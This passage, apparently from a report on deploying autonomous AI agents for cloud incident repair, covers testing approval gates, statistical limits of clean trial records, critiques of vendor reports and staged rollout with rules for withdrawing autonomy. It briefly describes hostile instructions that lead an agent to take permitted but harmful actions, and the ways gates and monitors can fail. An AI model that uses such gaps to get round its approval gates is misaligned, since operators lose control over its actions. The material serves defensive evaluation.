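In the paper's own test, a scripted program replaces the language model. This makes runs repeatable and lets testers send the gate bad requests that a good model would rarely make. But a scripted test can't measure how often a real model would be fooled, or whether it would find another route after a refusal. A company therefore needs to test the gate with scripted requests first and then test the whole agent.

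Some hostile instructions are hard to detect at a gate because they involve actions the agent is allowed to take, such as restarting a healthy service. Testers can look for these attacks by running the same incident with and without the hostile text. If the agent restarts the service only when the text is present, the attack has worked.

Test cases also lose some of their value once the designers have seen them, so a fair test keeps some hidden until the design is finished. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) tested approval gates on 87 constructed changes that each broke a rule. On the first run, the researchers' own gate let through 7 changes that should have gone to a reviewer. After they changed the gate, it let none through. The first result is a better guide to how the gate handles new cases, since the second shows that they fixed the ones they had seen. They also tested a numerical trust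 score on the 63 cases that a gate should have blocked outright. The score let 56 through with its published example settings and none with the best settings chosen in hindsight.

### What 300 clean trials prove

The earlier calculation for error-free repairs also applies to harmful actions. If an agent takes 300 independent actions in tests and none does harm, testers can rule out a harm rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. A rate just below that is still possible, and at 50 actions a day it would mean about one harmful action every two days.

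| Trials without a harmful action | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful actions at 50 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | one every 2 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | one every 20 days |
| 55,000 | 0.0055% | one a year |

The true rate may be much lower than these limits. But a company that would accept only one harmful action a year can't use a few hundred trials to show that its agent meets that standard. If one of the 300 actions had done harm, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

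The calculation also assumes that each trial is new evidence, which is rarely true. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 incidents repeated ten times each. If the agent always behaves the same way in the same incident, there are really only 30 trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%, or nearly five harmful actions a day. Agents vary somewhat between runs, so the truth is usually in between. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

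*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of repeats per incident and *ρ* measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *ρ* at 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the limit is just over 5%. By this reasoning, GuardedAct's 500 trials of five faults are much weaker evidence than 500 different incidents would be.

The trials also have to resemble the work the agent will do. If 290 of the 300 actions were restarts and 10 were changes to storage, the clean record is mostly evidence about restarts. For storage changes alone, ten clean trials are consistent with a harm rate of up to 26%. Constructed cases have a similar problem. *Trust Is Not a Score* treats its statistics as describing only its own test cases, because those cases were not randomly sampled from real changes.

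A clean record loses value when either the model or the system it acts on changes. A new dependency, for example, may make a once harmless restart dangerous. At 50 actions a day, 55,000 trials could take three years, and few systems stay the same for that long. For the worst actions, such as deleting a database, withholding the permission is much more practical than trying to prove that the agent will never misuse it.

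### Microsoft's report of over 90% autonomous resolution

A production deployment can supply far more incidents than a laboratory, but its results are useful only if the company publishes enough detail. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports impressive results for agents that repair network faults. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure Networking group and locates the deployment at "a major cloud provider" with millions of customers. One agent classifies the incident, another plans a repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. The plans come from playbooks based on how engineers resolved earlier incidents.

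In the abstract, Malik reports that the agents autonomously resolve more than 90% of incidents in "common incident categories". The results section gives that rate only for "well-understood failure modes", and says the agents resolve "the majority" of incidents in the categories the system supports. Malik doesn't say how many incidents this covers, which failures count as well understood or what share of all incidents they make up. If they made up 40%, resolving 90% of them would account for only 36% of all incidents, though that would still save engineers a lot of work.

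Malik also reports that autonomous repairs cut resolution time by two orders of magnitude, from hours to minutes, compared with human engineers. This is plausible for simple faults, since an agent can start at once while a minor incident may wait hours for an engineer. But the paper doesn't describe a controlled comparison or give the actual times. If the agents handled easier cases, that would explain some of the difference. A comparison with fixed scripts would also be more informative, because a script may repair a well-understood fault just as quickly.

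The safety results are harder still to interpret:

- The agents acted when no action was necessary in under 5% of cases, and none of these affected customers. This leaves out actions that were needed but wrong.
- Malik reports "zero critical incidents", explaining that no potentially harmful action reached production "without appropriate verification". A verified action can still do harm, as a correct check of an out-of-date plan can.
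- No autonomous action went beyond its predicted blast radius. A system that predicts a large radius for everything could also achieve this.
- Rollbacks were necessary in "a small percentage" of attempts, and all of them succeeded in time.

We can't tell how much these clean records prove without the number of actions, because zero harmful actions would be weak evidence out of 300 but strong evidence out of 55,000. A chart in the paper divides the incidents into those the agents resolved alone, resolved with human oversight, passed to people or rolled back, but the paper doesn't report how many safe repairs the guardrails blocked.

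Other production reports share some of these limits. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, mapped 1,794 studies of cloud and related systems, including 88 on agents for cloud operations. A relatively large share of those 88 had evidence from production. But every production report came from the operator that had built the agent, none had been independently replicated, and the results had no common benchmark. Balasubramanian does not name Malik's system, though Malik's paper has the same weakness.

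Balasubramanian conducted the mapping study alone, used a language model to sort the papers and judged them mainly from their abstracts, and so may have missed some replications. The study also included only peer-reviewed work, which excludes most company reports. Still, the finding fits the evidence from Google, which measured its own time savings.

Operators may be right about their own systems, and they are often the only people with the data. Some do publish unflattering figures. The operators of DualLane, one of the systems in the mapping study, reported a 7.1% rate of agent-caused errors after more than a year in use. But a company chooses which categories to include, what counts as harm and when to publish. An outside team could replicate the work by agreeing on those definitions in advance, then examining every incident in a fixed period, including those the agent never attempted.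 A customer choosing an agent can ask the vendor for the same counts.

### From past incidents to live repairs

A company has to test the agent on its own systems, whatever the vendor reports. It can do this in stages, with more at risk in each one.

Testing can start with past incidents, which puts no users at risk. The agent sees the logs and alerts up to the moment when the engineer decided what to do. The testers have to remove anything written later, such as the incident report, or the agent may read the answer there. They should also include false alarms and incidents where the right response was to wait. The main limit is that old logs can't show what a different repair would have done. If the engineer restarted a server but the agent would have moved traffic, the testers have to estimate the effect of the move or try it on a replica.

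Next, the agent watches live incidents without acting. It receives the same alerts as the operator and records what it would do and when. This tests whether it can cope with missing data, unfamiliar faults and current traffic. The operator shouldn't see its proposals yet, because they could influence her decisions and make the two agree more often. The company can also run the guardrails on these proposals and count how many good ones the guardrails would have blocked.

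In the third stage, the agent carries out repairs that the operator approves. The company can now measure real effects, such as failed repairs, damage to healthy services and rollbacks. It should also record every repair the operator refuses and why. A high approval rate isn't enough to justify the next stage, since operators may have approved requests without reading them. The outcomes of the approved repairs are better evidence, but they may overstate how well the agent would do without approval, because the operator may have stopped some bad repairs.

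Then the company can let the agent act alone within narrow bounds. It might start by allowing one action, such as restarting a stateless service, on a few services and only during working hours. Both Malik and Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe moving from human approval to autonomy for specific kinds of incident. Malik's criteria for this move include the agent's success rate, how many of its actions are unnecessary or wrong, how often actions are rolled back and how often people override the agent, but the paper doesn't give the thresholds.

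The company also needs a rule for taking autonomy away. In Malik's system, an agent that fails too often in one category of incident returns to a lower level of autonomy for that category. A rise in failures across all categories can restrict the whole system to giving advice. Frequent overrides by engineers lead to a review.

A stricter threshold for withdrawing autonomy catches more bad agents but also restricts more good ones. Suppose a company withdraws autonomy if three of the last 100 repairs fail. In any given set of 100, an agent with a true failure rate of 5% would reach that limit about 88% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would reach it about 8% of the time. Restricting a good agent by mistake takes up some of the operators' time, which is usually a smaller loss than letting a bad one keep acting alone. But a single serious harm, such as a deleted database, should end autonomy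 for that kind of action at once.

After a major change to the model, its tools or the service, the agent should return at least to the observation stage. Testing the agent on past incidents can reveal obvious new mistakes within hours, and having it observe live incidents for a few days can reveal others before it changes anything.
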